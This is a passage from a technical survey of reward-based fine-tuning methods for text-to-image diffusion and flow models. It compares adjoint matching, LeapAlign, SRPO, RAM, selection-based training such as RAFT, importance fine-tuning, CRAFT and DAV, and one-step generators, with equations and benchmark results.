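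Guo and colleagues compared their noise-free version with ReFL and DRaFT on FLUX.2-Klein, using the preference model HPSv2 as the reward. With one backward step, adjoint matching raised the score from 0.290 to 0.413. ReFL reached 0.466 and DRaFT 0.458, and each of their updates took about a quarter less time. Following the gradient through all 20 steps was more than ten times slower than using one, and reached only 0.382. ReFL and DRaFT lost more of the base model's variety. On a measure of how much of the base model's range the trained model still covers, adjoint matching scored 0.38, DRaFT 0.08 and ReFL 0.05. Adjoint matching includes a penalty for departing from the base model, while ReFL and DRaFT simply raise the reward until training stops.

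LeapAlign gets the gradient to early steps by shortening the path. The program generates an image in 25 steps, picks two random times k and j with k earlier in generation, and connects them with two large leaps:

x̂ⱼ = xₖ − (k − j) · v(xₖ)

x̂₀ = xⱼ − j · v(xⱼ)

Here v is the velocity, and time runs from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished image. A single leap is inaccurate, so the program uses the actual xⱼ and x₀ from the 25-step run to compute values, and uses the leaps only to compute gradients. The reward model therefore scores the image that the 25-step run produced. The gradient passes through two network runs, however many steps the sampler takes.

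With k = 0.8 and j = 0.3, the velocity at j affects the final image with weight 0.3 and the velocity at k with weight 0.5. The velocity at k also changes the input to the network at j. This indirect effect has weight 0.15 times the network's derivative, which can be very large. An earlier method, DRTune, discards the indirect effect. Liang and colleagues scale it to 0.3 for HPS-v2.1, which worked better than removing it or keeping it in full. They also give less weight to leaps that land far from the real trajectory, and stop increasing an image's reward once that reward passes a threshold.

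After 300 updates on 16 GPUs, LeapAlign raised the HPS-v2.1 score of FLUX.1-dev from 0.308 to 0.409. ReFL, DRaFT-LV and DRTune reached between 0.385 and 0.388. MixGRPO, a more efficient relative of Flow-GRPO, reached 0.369, though it was trained on three rewards at once. Liang and colleagues implemented DRaFT-LV and DRTune themselves and adapted ReFL to FLUX, so some of the differences may come from tuning.

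SRPO (Semantic Relative Preference Optimization) takes a different route to the early steps. It adds known noise ε to an image and asks the network to predict only a small part of that noise. The program removes the rest exactly:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − Δσ · predicted noise − (σₜ − Δσ) · ε) / αₜ

where σₜ is the amount of noise in xₜ, αₜ is the weight of the clean image, and Δσ is the part left to the network. Even a very noisy starting point gives a clear image for the reward model to score, and the gradient passes through one network run.

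SRPO also changes the reward. It scores the same image with two versions of the prompt, such as one beginning "Realistic photo" and one beginning "CG Render", and uses the difference between the scores as the reward. A preference model's general bias toward reddish or smooth images raises both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes much of it. The reward must still be differentiable, and the words added to the prompt work well only if they were common in the reward model's training data.

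Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with SRPO for ten minutes on 32 GPUs, or 5.3 GPU-hours, while their DanceGRPO run took 480 GPU-hours. Ten trained annotators and three experts rated images for 500 prompts. With SRPO, the share rated excellent for realism rose from 8.2% to 38.9%, and the share rated excellent overall rose from 5.3% to 29.4%. With ReFL and DanceGRPO, the share rated excellent for realism fell to between 5% and 6%. SRPO's HPS-v2.1 score stayed at the base model's 0.289, so that score did not reflect the improvement. They also report that replacing the generated images with real photographs improved realism further. That version requires real data, although it uses the same reward and loss.

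### Reinforce Adjoint Matching

*Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues, 2026) keeps the regression from adjoint matching but uses REINFORCE to remove the reward gradient. The method, RAM, works with any reward and resembles ordinary flow-model training.

Adjoint matching needs to know how a small change in a noisy image xₜ affects the expected final reward. Such a change makes some clean images more likely and others less likely. The gradient of the expected reward is therefore

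average of [ r(x₀) · ∇ log p(x₀ | xₜ) ]

over the clean images x₀ that could follow, with the derivative taken with respect to xₜ. This expression contains the reward's value but not its derivative. By Bayes' rule, ∇ log p(x₀ | xₜ) is the gradient of the known noising density minus the score of the model's noisy images. A flow model's velocity determines its score, so both terms are available. They combine into a target for the velocity v:

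target = v_base(xₜ) + r(x₀) · [ (ε − x₀) − v(xₜ) ]

In pretraining, x₀ is a training image and a flow model learns to predict ε − x₀ (with time running from clean images to noise). If the base and current velocities are both 1.0 and ε − x₀ is 1.4, a reward of 0.5 gives a target of 1.2, which moves the model towards producing x₀. A reward of −0.5 gives a target of 0.8, which moves it away. A reward of zero gives the base velocity.

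One update has four parts:

1. Generate clean images with any sampler, including a noise-free one.
2. Score them, subtract the mean for each prompt, divide by the standard deviation across the batch, and multiply by a fixed coefficient.
3. Add fresh noise to each image at eight random noise levels.
4. Train the velocity towards the target by least squares, treating the target as fixed.

Tilting changes how likely each clean image is, but not how noise is added to it. In step 3, the program can therefore construct noisy images directly instead of recording them along a trajectory. The table compares the resources that this procedure and the other methods use under the experimental settings described here.

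| Method | Reward must be differentiable | Sampling steps per training image | Network runs in one gradient path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | No | 10, with added noise | 1 |
| ReFL | Yes | Up to 25 | 1 |
| DRaFT-LV | Yes | 25 | 1 |
| Adjoint matching (Guo and colleagues) | Yes | 20 | 1, after a backward pass over 1 to 20 steps |
| LeapAlign | Yes | 25 | 2 |
| SRPO | Yes | 25 | 1 |
| RAM | No | 20 | 1 |

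RAM is simple because it makes two approximations. First, it treats finished images with added noise as samples from the model's own trajectories, which is exact only at the start of training and at the optimum. Second, it ignores how a change in xₜ affects the remaining control energy, because estimating that term for images is either too noisy or too slow. In a two-dimensional test, Bergmeister and colleagues found that RAM had the lowest variance and matched the target distribution as well as versions that kept the term.

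The second approximation does have a measurable effect in the one-number example, where the prior is N(0, 1) and the posterior is N(1, 1/2). At pure noise, alignment should shift the mean of the clean value by 1. Bergmeister and colleagues prove that the exact shift is the covariance between the reward and the clean value, averaged over all strengths of tilt from none to full. Here that covariance falls from 2 to 0.5 and averages 1. RAM uses only the covariance under the current model, which is 0.5 once the model reaches the posterior. The target then pulls the mean back below 1, so RAM tends to stop short of the correct answer.

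RAM is exact for a Gaussian base distribution with a linear reward, and nearly exact for any weak reward. The image experiments multiplied the normalised rewards by 100 or 1,000, so their rewards were far from weak. Any loss of exactness matters less in preference tuning than it would in an inverse problem, where the temperature can't be chosen freely.

Bergmeister and colleagues trained SD3.5-M, which has 2.5 billion parameters, on four H100 GPUs. Each update used 48 prompts with 24 images per prompt, which gave 1,152 images and 9,216 noisy training examples. They trained a separate model for each of three rewards: GenEval's automatic check of object counts, colours and positions, the text-rendering check, and PickScore. The scores below come from prompts not used in training.

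| | GenEval | Text rendering | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.64 | 0.56 | 21.79 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | 0.92 | 23.31 |
| RAM | 0.97 | 0.97 | 23.67 |
| Updates, Flow-GRPO | Over 5,000 | 1,200 | Over 3,000 |
| Updates, RAM | 270 | 60 | 300 |
| GPU-hours per update, Flow-GRPO | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| GPU-hours per update, RAM | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

RAM matched Flow-GRPO's best scores in about 50 times fewer updates on GenEval, 48 times fewer on text rendering and 34 times fewer on PickScore. The full RAM runs took about 180 GPU-hours on GenEval, 26 on text rendering and 120 on PickScore, while Flow-GRPO's GenEval run took more than 3,500. Bergmeister and colleagues attribute the speed to RAM's eight independent noisy copies of each image. The noisy images along a single Flow-GRPO trajectory resemble each other, so they provide less new information.

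This comparison uses the original Flow-GRPO, and later variants are faster. The GRPO survey reports that one of them, SuperFlow, got better results than Flow-GRPO with 5% to 56% of the training steps. RAM also did at least as well as AWM and DiffusionNFT, two other methods that train on noised copies of the model's own images. On GenEval, DiffusionNFT reached 0.95 in 900 updates and AWM reached 0.83 in 300, though AWM's designers recommend a larger batch. The comparison didn't include adjoint matching, which can't use the first two rewards. On text rendering, RAM was more accurate than Flow-GRPO but produced lower-quality images.

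### How strong the alignment becomes

The rule-based scores are close to their maximum, but they measure narrow skills. A text-rendering score of 0.97 means about three characters in a hundred need correcting, not that 97% of signs are perfect. In Flow-GRPO's version of the task, every training and test prompt asks for a sign with given words. The GenEval training prompts come from the same templates as the test prompts, although Liu and colleagues removed duplicates, including prompts that differ only in the order of the objects. The results show that a model can learn to follow a well-defined kind of instruction almost without error, but not that it can follow a paragraph-long description as reliably.

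Whether training can use the check itself makes a large difference. LeapAlign needs a differentiable reward, so Liang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on GenEval prompts with HPS-v2.1, a general preference score. The GenEval score rose from 0.65 to 0.74. Accuracy rose from 45% to 66% on prompts that assign colours to particular objects, but only from 20% to 30% on spatial positions. RAM reached 0.97 with a different base model, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, a general preference score evidently contains only a weak signal about where objects are placed relative to each other.

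A preference reward can even lower such scores. When Xue and colleagues trained FLUX on HPS-v2.1 with general prompts, its preference score rose from 0.304 to 0.372 while GenEval fell from 0.659 to 0.561. Adding a reward for image-text agreement raised GenEval to 0.687, but the preference score then reached only 0.343.

Training from the reward improves learned preference scores more than training from pairs does. The next table combines results for SD3.5-M on DrawBench, a standard set of test prompts, from Bergmeister and colleagues and from Chen and colleagues' photograph experiments. The two groups measured almost identical scores for the base model, which suggests their set-ups are comparable. Flow-GRPO and RAM used PickScore as the reward here.

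| Training of SD3.5-M | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic | DeQA (quality) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.40–22.42 | 0.79–0.82 | 5.41–5.44 | 4.08–4.09 |
| Diffusion-DPO, 851,000 pairs | 22.70 | 0.97 | 5.44 | 3.96 |
| Photographs, 512 pairs | 22.80 | 1.08 | 5.55 | 4.26 |
| Flow-GRPO | 23.53 | 1.28 | 5.92 | 4.22 |
| RAM | 23.95 | 1.36 | 6.11 | 4.17 |

Flow-GRPO and RAM should do well on PickScore because they trained on it. They also lead on ImageReward and the aesthetic score, which they didn't train on, but those two scoring models learned from judgements similar to PickScore's and may share its biases. The 512 photographs did slightly better on image quality than either Flow-GRPO or RAM.

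PickScore and the Diffusion-DPO model in this table both learned from Pick-a-Pic users' choices between pairs of images. Fitting a reward to those choices and then training on newly generated images raised PickScore at least four times as much as training on the pairs directly. Some of that difference arises because the reward-trained models optimised the same score that the table reports, and some because they used much more compute. Another likely cause is that they kept generating new images to learn from.

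### Exploration and rare rewards

When a model trains from a reward, each improvement changes the images it learns from next. If a model spells a sign correctly in one image out of ten, a group of 24 images will usually contain two or three correct signs, and training makes them more common. Once half the images are correct, a group of the same size contains about twelve examples of what the model still gets wrong. The group's average reward also rises, so an image that received a positive advantage early in training may receive a negative one later.

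The reward can give a high score to an image that nobody has made before, so the best example in a dataset doesn't limit the result. Liu and colleagues report that Flow-GRPO beat supervised fine-tuning, reward-weighted fine-tuning and a flow-model version of DPO by a large margin. It also beat versions of those methods that kept generating new samples, so exploration isn't the only reason for its success. Reducing the sampler's noise made training much less efficient.

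Exploration stops working when the base model almost never produces a rewarded image. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct image and 0 otherwise. If every image in a group fails, the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. The table shows how often a group of 24 contains at least one success.

| Chance that one image succeeds | Groups of 24 with at least one success |
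|---|---|
| 5% | 71% |
| 1% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 2.4% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0024% |

For the last row, a training run with 1,152 images per update would produce one success about every 870 updates, but RAM's entire GenEval run had 270 updates. A single success would also have little lasting effect, because many updates on other images would follow before the next success.

Partial credit makes the reward less sparse. For a prompt that asks for four apples, Flow-GRPO's counting reward gives 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 to images with one, two and three apples. The model can then improve from one apple to two before it has ever drawn four. The text-rendering reward likewise gives partial credit for individual characters. When the prompt specifies positions or colours, an image with the right number of objects gets part of the reward, and the rest depends on their position or colour. Partial credit works only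 if the intermediate stages lead towards the goal and the base model can reach the first of them.

Prompts that are too easy waste samples in the same way, since 24 correct images in a group also get equal rewards. Liu and colleagues set the mix of training prompts according to the base model's accuracy on each task. Prompts about spatial positions got the largest share, and prompts with a single object got none. SuperFlow adjusts the group size during training, generating more images for prompts whose rewards vary most.

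Reward gradients have an advantage because they give the model a direction in which to improve even a bad image. But that direction only describes small changes, so it may make a malformed dog look slightly better without indicating that the picture needs a second dog. Reward gradients also depend on the reward model being accurate for images far from its training data, and learned reward models often aren't.

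A reward can only rank images the model generates, so when neither partial credit nor a gradient leads to the desired image, training requires examples. MaPO trained SDXL to draw cartoons from 5,000 preference pairs, even though SDXL's own images were far from that style.

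## Training on the model's own selected samples

Another way to use a reward is to generate a batch of images with the model, select some based on their reward, and train the model on those with the ordinary diffusion loss, as if they were real images. No gradient passes through the sampler or the reward, and the alignment stage needs no outside images. The result depends heavily on the selection rule. The obvious rule, keeping the images with the highest reward, does nothing to keep the model close to the base model.

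### Keeping the best of K

*RAFT* (2023), short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, applied this rule to generative models, including a text-to-image model. For each prompt, the model generates K samples and the program keeps the best. The model then trains on the kept samples, and the cycle repeats. Because generation and training are separate stages, the method needs less memory than standard reinforcement learning, and the samples can come from any source. People can also inspect the selected set before training, which *RAFT* presents as a safeguard against reward hacking.

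Best-of-K selection uses only the ranking of the rewards. In the three-image example, image C has the highest reward and a base probability of 5%. With K = 4, its share rises to 19% after one round, 56% after two and 96% after three, and there is no temperature to set where the rise stops. The share would rise just as fast if C's reward were 1.01 instead of 3, because C would still rank above B, whose reward is 1.

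In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed a softer version in which the chance of keeping each of the K samples is proportional to exp(r). When K is very large, each round multiplies the model's distribution by exp(r), so after t rounds the model samples from the base distribution tilted at temperature 1/t. The number of rounds therefore sets the temperature, as the KL penalty otherwise would. Over the first three rounds, C's share rises from 5% to 42%, 89% and 99%.

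Ferbach and colleagues also proved that the process converges to the base distribution restricted to the images with the highest reward, for any K above 1. Each round raises the average of exp(r) by at least an amount proportional to the variance of exp(r), so progress can slow as the samples become more alike. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, selecting images by a classifier's confidence amplified the classifier's biases.

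### Accounting for the distance from the base model

Importance fine-tuning, the method of Denker and colleagues, corrects the selection rule. It gives each image the weight

w(x) = exp(r(x)/τ) · p(x)/q(x)

where p is the base model's distribution and q is the current model's. An image that the current model already produces more often than the base model needs a higher reward to get the same weight. If q is the tilted distribution, every image has the same weight, Z, and selection changes nothing.

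Instead of computing p(x) and q(x), the program compares the probabilities of the whole trajectory under the two models. One round has four steps:

1. Generate trajectories with the current correction u added to the base model's score.
2. Compute each trajectory's log-weight, r(x₀)/τ − Σ [ ½σₜ²‖uₜ‖²Δ + σₜ√Δ · uₜ·ε ], where the sum runs over the sampling steps and ε is the random noise drawn at each step.
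3. Accept the final image with probability min(1, w/c).
4. Train u on the accepted images with the score-matching loss.

The sampler has already computed every number in the sum. If the previous round's regression was exact, the model's trajectories look like accepted images with noise added step by step, so the trajectory ratio equals the image ratio. A real network fits only approximately, so two trajectories that end at the same image can receive different weights.

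The number c controls the share of images accepted. The program finds c by bisection so that this share matches a preset value, usually between 10% and 60%. Without the cap at 1, a few images with very large weights could make up almost the whole training set. The cap makes each round less accurate, but later rounds can compensate.

Suppose 56% of the samples pass in every round of the three-image example, and the model fits the accepted images exactly. The table compares image C's share under importance selection at temperature 1 with its share when the program keeps the 56% of samples with the highest rewards.

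| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rewards | 5% | 9% | 16% | 28% | 51% | 91% | 100% |
| Importance weights | 5% | 9% | 16% | 28% | 42% | 42% | 42% |

At first, both rules accept every copy of C. Once C is common enough, the importance rule starts rejecting some copies, and the model settles at the correct share of 42%.

Denker and colleagues prove that the free energy, defined as the KL divergence minus the average of r/τ, never rises from one round to the next. They show first that selection by the capped weights cannot raise it. Retraining then replaces the accepted trajectories with fresh noisy versions of the same clean images, which leaves the reward unchanged and cannot increase the KL divergence. The theorem assumes unlimited samples and a perfect fit, and it does not rule out the free energy levelling off above its minimum.

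The implementation departs from the theorem in two ways. Because generating images takes the most compute, accepted images go into a replay buffer, and training draws its batches from there. If the program makes room by deleting random images, the proof still works, because the buffer is then a moving average of old and new distributions. In practice, the program deletes the oldest images, which has no such proof but gave similar results and converged faster. Some experiments also penalize the size of u to preserve diversity.

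### Digits and flowers

A first test used the same kind of 25-cluster grid as the experiments with relative trajectory balance. Importance fine-tuning closely reproduced five targets, including one made of only the four corner clusters.

The next test trained an MNIST model to draw one chosen digit. The smooth reward was a classifier's log-probability for that digit. The other reward was 1 if the classifier's top prediction was that digit and 0 otherwise, so it had no useful gradient. The table averages the results for the digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Like KID, FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

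| Method | Reward | Correct digit | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier guidance, no fine-tuning | Smooth | 99.9% | 25 |
| Control loss with VarGrad | Smooth | 93.5% | 41 |
| Importance fine-tuning | Smooth | 94.6% | 32 |
| Importance fine-tuning | Yes/no | 92.4% | 37 |
| Best of 10 samples | Yes/no | 58.8% | 526 |
| Best of 40 samples | Yes/no | 95.0% | 64 |

Importance fine-tuning did only slightly worse when it had only the yes/no reward. Its average lead over VarGrad comes largely from the digit 6, where its FID was 28 and VarGrad's was 83. VarGrad did better on both measures for 2 and 8. The best-of-K rows use only 100 images each, which in itself inflates FID. Without training, choosing from forty samples per picture is enough to find the right digit most of the time, but the model has to generate all forty for every picture.

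Denker and colleagues then varied the temperature for the digit 2.

| Temperature | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct digit | 7.9% | 17.3% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 98.5% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| FID | 1,458 | 934 | 124 | 85 | 122 | 151 | 150 |

At high temperatures, the model barely differs from the base model and generates all the digits. Below 0.5, it generates the right digit but with less variety. Exact sampling from a class requires temperature 1, so the better FID at 0.5 is probably due to imperfect training or a flaw in the base model or classifier.

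In inverse problems, almost none of the base model's images fit a given measurement, so the method simulates a new measurement from each accepted image and trains u to take that measurement as input. One network can then handle many measurements. The image-measurement pairs are like those *DEFT* uses, except that the images are synthetic.

The test was 2× super-resolution on the Flowers dataset with 5% noise, and training took about 8 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Importance fine-tuning reached the highest log-likelihood of the methods compared. DPS gave overly smooth pictures, and VarGrad's looked similar but had a lower average reward. Best-of-K selection failed because good matches were too rare. In 64 samples for each of five test images, uncertainty was greatest around object edges, which is plausible for a blurred measurement.

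### Three prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5

The text-to-image experiment used ImageReward and trained a separate model for each of three prompts. Each cell in the table gives the average reward, then the diversity, over 100 samples. Diversity is one minus the similarity of the images' CLIP features. RTB is relative trajectory balance.

| Method | "A green colored rabbit." | "Two roses in a vase." | "Two dogs in the park." | Training hours | Peak memory |
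|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.207 / 0.154 | 1.130 / 0.108 | 0.518 / 0.193 | – | 9 GB |
| Best of 6 | 1.334 / 0.149 | 1.619 / 0.121 | 0.970 / 0.161 | – | – |
| DPOK | 1.621 / 0.065 | 1.592 / 0.106 | 1.013 / 0.144 | 28 | 34 GB |
| RTB | 1.435 / 0.092 | 1.501 / 0.127 | 1.058 / 0.174 | 17 | 20 GB |
| Adjoint matching | 1.706 / 0.050 | 1.504 / 0.088 | 1.325 / 0.132 | 4 | 36 GB |
| Importance fine-tuning | 1.462 / 0.051 | 1.534 / 0.077 | 1.010 / 0.120 | 7 | 16 GB |

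On the rabbit prompt, importance fine-tuning lost as much diversity as adjoint matching but gained less reward. Denker and colleagues describe the diversity of importance fine-tuning as comparable to that of DPOK and RTB, but both of those methods kept more diversity on all three prompts. With so few prompts, small gaps such as 1.010 against 1.013 are not meaningful. Adjoint matching updated the whole network, whereas the other fine-tuning methods trained only small added matrices (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA). When adjoint matching also used LoRA, its rewards on the roses and dogs prompts fell to 1.230 and 0.780.

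The practical advantage of importance fine-tuning is that it needs only modest hardware. It ran on a consumer graphics card, while DPOK and adjoint matching ran on a data-centre A100, so the three methods' running times are not directly comparable. Their default settings also trade memory against time differently.

Best-of-6, which generates six images and keeps the best, needs no training, beat all the trained models on the roses, and kept nearly all the diversity on the rabbits. Its drawback is that every picture requires generating five extra images. Importance fine-tuning generated 3,200 images over its 25 training rounds, so it needs fewer images than best-of-6 only after 640 pictures of the same prompt, not counting the computation for gradient updates. A model trained on many prompts at once would compare much better, but this experiment did not test one.

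The score-matching loss does not fix the strength of classifier-free guidance, so a user can adjust it after training. The usual strength of 7.5 could oversaturate the fine-tuned model's colours, and the evaluation used 5.

### A single round with 100 images

Composite Reward Assisted Fine-Tuning selects images only once. In *CRAFT*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) started with 10,000 prompts from a preference dataset and had the language model Qwen-Plus rewrite them in more detail. The base model then generated images for the original and rewritten prompts. HPS-v2.1, PickScore and an aesthetic model scored every image against the original prompt.

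The filter kept an image from a rewritten prompt only if it beat the image from the original prompt on all three scores. This left 2,312 images, and the 100 with the highest combined score became the training set. The alignment stage therefore uses no real training data.

Training pairs the selected images with the original, shorter prompts. The model learns to generate images from a short prompt that it could previously generate from a detailed one, so part of the improvement presumably comes from the language model's descriptions. The loss is the diffusion loss multiplied by each image's group-relative advantage. Sun and colleagues show that this loss gives a lower bound on the objective of group-based reinforcement learning. They replace the model's log-likelihood with its usual diffusion bound and assume a small update, so their result provides little information about the later part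 of a run, when the model has moved away from the one that generated the images.

The main result is that training is up to 220 times faster than with earlier methods, counting only fine-tuning. The table also includes the compute used to generate and filter the images, in H100 GPU-hours.

| Method | SD1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-KTO | 416 | – |
| Diffusion-DPO | 81 | 638 |
| SPO | 22 | 63 |
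| CRAFT, fine-tuning only | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| CRAFT, whole procedure | 8.8 | 24.1 |

The largest ratio, against Diffusion-KTO, falls from 219 to 47. SPO is a closer comparison because, like CRAFT, it generates its own training images. CRAFT's advantage over SPO is about 2.5 times.

CRAFT also did well on quality. On SDXL with the HPDv2 test prompts, it raised the ImageReward score, which the filter did not use, from 0.82 to 1.31, compared with 1.04 for Diffusion-DPO and 1.10 for SPO. The overall GenEval score rose from 55.1% to 58.0%, but accuracy on object counts, which none of the three scoring models measures directly, fell from 42.8% to 36.9%.

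Plain supervised training on the same 100 images produced about 70% of CRAFT's gain in both HPS-v2.1 and ImageReward, so the choice of images matters more than the advantage weights. Exact ranking after the filter matters less, since a random 500 of the 2,312 images gave an ImageReward score of 1.11, close to the 1.14 from the top 100. All 2,312 images gave 0.99. Training on the larger sets also ran for more steps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of set size.

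CRAFT trains on a fixed dataset, so it cannot learn from the mistakes or successes of the model as it changes during training. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this limits exploration and that online reinforcement learning may ultimately perform better. They propose repeating the cycle of generation and training, which would again require a way to stop the tilts from accumulating.

### Searching for better samples

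Selecting samples discards most of what the model generates. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces DAV, which uses a search to produce better training samples and alternates between searching and training. In the search step, the sampler proposes several candidates for the next noisy image, predicts the clean image behind each one, and picks one at random, favouring those with higher reward. Reward gradients can guide the proposals when available. In the training step, the model learns to reproduce the resulting trajectories by maximum likelihood, which minimises the forward KL.

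Each search tilts the latest model rather than the base model, so the tilts can build up, as in reward-ranked fine-tuning. The DAV-KL variant penalizes departures from the original model. The table shows results for SD1.5 with 40 animal prompts and an aesthetic score as the reward. Diversity is the average perceptual difference between images.

| Method | Aesthetic score | Diversity | ImageReward |
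|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |

DAV gained the most reward and lost less diversity than DDPO or DRaFT, even though the DDPO and DRaFT results come from the last checkpoint before their images deteriorated. DAV-KL's reward was about a point lower than DAV's, but its diversity and ImageReward were better. Lee and colleagues say the main limitation is the amount of computation the search requires. DAS, an existing search method, reached a reward of 7.22 without training and kept the base model's diversity of 0.65, so training is worthwhile mainly when a user needs many images or a higher score.

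*DOHF* uses samples to estimate the h-transform's correction directly. From one noisy image, the program draws several possible next images and predicts the clean result of each, reusing a velocity it has already computed. It scores these predictions and averages the directions that led to them, giving more weight to those with higher-scoring predictions. This weighted average estimates ∇ log hₜ, and the model learns the corresponding velocity by regression. The reward does not have to be differentiable. The samples normally come from a slowly updated copy of the model.

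Training on the model's own samples helps most clearly when good samples are rare. In a two-dimensional test, almost all the reward went to a cluster containing 1% of the base model's samples. Training on samples from the frozen base model raised the cluster's share to 14.9% after 2,000 updates. *DOHF* reached 100% after 200 updates by using samples from the evolving model. This result is correct because multiplying the base distribution by this reward leaves only the rare cluster. With other rewards, repeating the multiplication would overshoot the target distribution.

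On SD3.5-M at 256 × 256, *DOHF* raised GenEval from 41.4% to 62.5% and ImageReward from 0.25 to 1.33 after 2,000 updates, with guidance in both cases. Diversity fell from 0.674 to 0.521. Flow-GRPO reached 45.7% on GenEval and 1.02 on ImageReward after 9,000 updates, but kept more diversity, at 0.588. Without guidance, *DOHF* scored only 44.3% on GenEval, so much of its lead on that test comes from guidance. Because of the low resolution, these results can't be compared with the much higher GenEval scores from the RAM experiments.

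### Samples the model cannot reach

Denker and colleagues note that good samples must already lie within the pretrained model's range. Selection only raises the share of images that the model already generates. A round that accepts 10% of the samples can increase an image's share at most tenfold, and only if the image is among those samples. A type of image with a one-in-a-million chance per sample would have about a 0.3% chance of appearing among the 3,200 samples in their text-to-image run.

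Two of the methods extend this range without outside images. CRAFT's detailed prompts can produce images that the model rarely makes from the short ones. DAV's search steers a trajectory towards high reward before the image is finished. The aesthetic score did not rise when Lee and colleagues replaced the search with reweighting of ordinary samples, or when they kept searching from the original model instead of the updated one. This suggests that neither the search nor the training rounds are enough alone.

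If neither approach finds a good sample, Denker and colleagues suggest using off-policy samples from another method. The program can still calculate importance weights for them, but with a longer formula than it uses for the model's own trajectories.

### Narrowing over repeated rounds

Repeated training on a model's own output can reduce variety even without a reward. For example, a normal distribution refitted 25 times by maximum likelihood, each time to 64 new samples from the previous fit, loses about a third of its variance on average, because each fit slightly underestimates the spread. Selection speeds up this loss. Importance weights counteract it by favouring images that the model has come to produce too rarely, but they cannot restore a kind of image that no longer appears in any batch.

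*DOHF* reports this problem in a test on 12 × 12 tables of whole numbers with prescribed row and column totals. Sampling from the evolving model, which had helped it find the rare cluster, made it collapse onto nearly identical tables here. Samples were therefore generated from the base model again, and training still reduced the average error in the totals from 0.80 to 0.21 in standardised units.

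*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) lists several remedies from other work, including adding fresh real data in every round, keeping earlier samples alongside new real ones, correcting synthetic samples with expert rules, and using negative guidance during generation. The selection rule can also favour diverse training samples. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), this made models less likely to memorise their training images and lowered FID.

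Ferbach and colleagues prove that mixing in reference samples, either real images or the original model's output, keeps the drift bounded while still raising the reward. If half of every training set comes from the reference, no image's probability can fall below half its reference value. In the three-image example with very large K, the shares of A, B and C settle at 37%, 14% and 49%. Mixing prevents collapse, but these shares differ from those of the tilted distribution, which are 29%, 29% and 42%.

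*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) argues that mixing in real data does not fully restore diversity. It proposes alternating between conflicting rewards instead, so that the same images are not selected every round. This requires at least two rewards that a user wants to satisfy, but a text-rendering check or a single measurement provides only one.

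## One-step generators with and without a data loss

A one-step generator needs little compute for the reward gradient, because the gradient passes through the network only once. But it lacks the chain of noisy images that most alignment methods use to steer samples and limit drift.

Besides the reward, training needs something to keep the generator close to what it learned in pretraining. Some methods use a diffusion model or samples from the original generator, while Variational Flow Maps uses real images.

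### From noise to image in one jump

A flow model predicts the velocity at a single point, so its sampler takes many small steps. A flow map predicts where the flow would end up after a longer stretch of time. MeanFlow, with images at time 0 and noise at time 1, writes the jump from time t to an earlier time s as

xₛ = xₜ − (t − s) · u(xₜ, s, t)

where u is the average velocity along the path. Setting t = 1 and s = 0 gives the one-step generator f(z) = z − u(z, 0, 1). Several shorter jumps in a row usually give a better image.

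Training does not have to simulate the path, because differentiating the formula shows that u must equal v − (t − s) · du/dt, where v is the ordinary velocity at xₜ. The program computes the right-hand side from an image and a noise sample, then trains u to match it by least squares. Like the diffusion loss, this MeanFlow loss needs images.

Policy gradients and adjoint matching transfer poorly to these generators. Lee and colleagues adapted both to MeanFlow by treating each jump as a small, noisy step, and tested them on eight two-dimensional clusters. With few steps, both matched the tilted distribution much less well, and neither could be applied to a single step. Guidance methods such as DPS correct intermediate sampling steps, which a one-step generator doesn't have. A direct KL penalty requires the density of the generator's images, which is usually too hard to compute.

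### A diffusion model in place of images

Luo's Diff-Instruct++, from October 2024, was the first method for aligning one-step text-to-image generators with human preferences. It adds noise to the generator's images and compares them with the noisy images of a frozen diffusion model. The loss is

average of −r(x) + β ∫ w(t) · KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ) dt

Here qₜ is the density of the generator's images at noise level t, pₜ is that of the diffusion model, w(t) weights the noise levels, and β sets the strength of the restraint.

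The gradient of the KL term depends only on the difference between the scores of qₜ and pₜ. The frozen diffusion model supplies the score of pₜ. To estimate the score of qₜ, the program trains an assistant diffusion model on the generator's latest images with the ordinary diffusion loss, alternating between updates to the assistant and updates to the generator. Neither update uses photographs, because the frozen model has already learned from them.

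Averaging the KL over noise levels makes the scores easier to estimate, but it changes the target. In the one-number example, suppose aₜ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the total weight is 1. The optimal distribution then has a mean of 1.33 instead of 1, because adding noise reduces the penalty on shifting the mean. Doubling the penalty corrects the mean but leaves a variance of 0.32 instead of 0.5.

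Luo also shows that classifier-free guidance fits into this objective as a second reward for images that are more probable under the diffusion model with the prompt than without it.

In Diff-Instruct\*, Luo and three co-authors replaced the KL with a direct measure of the distance between the two scores. If y is their difference, the penalty is

√(‖y‖² + c²) − c

with a constant c. This grows like a square for small differences but only linearly for large ones. The program evaluates it at noisy versions of the generator's own images. A KL involves the ratio of two densities, which can become unstable where one is close to zero, and Luo and the co-authors suggest this as the reason their version trained better.

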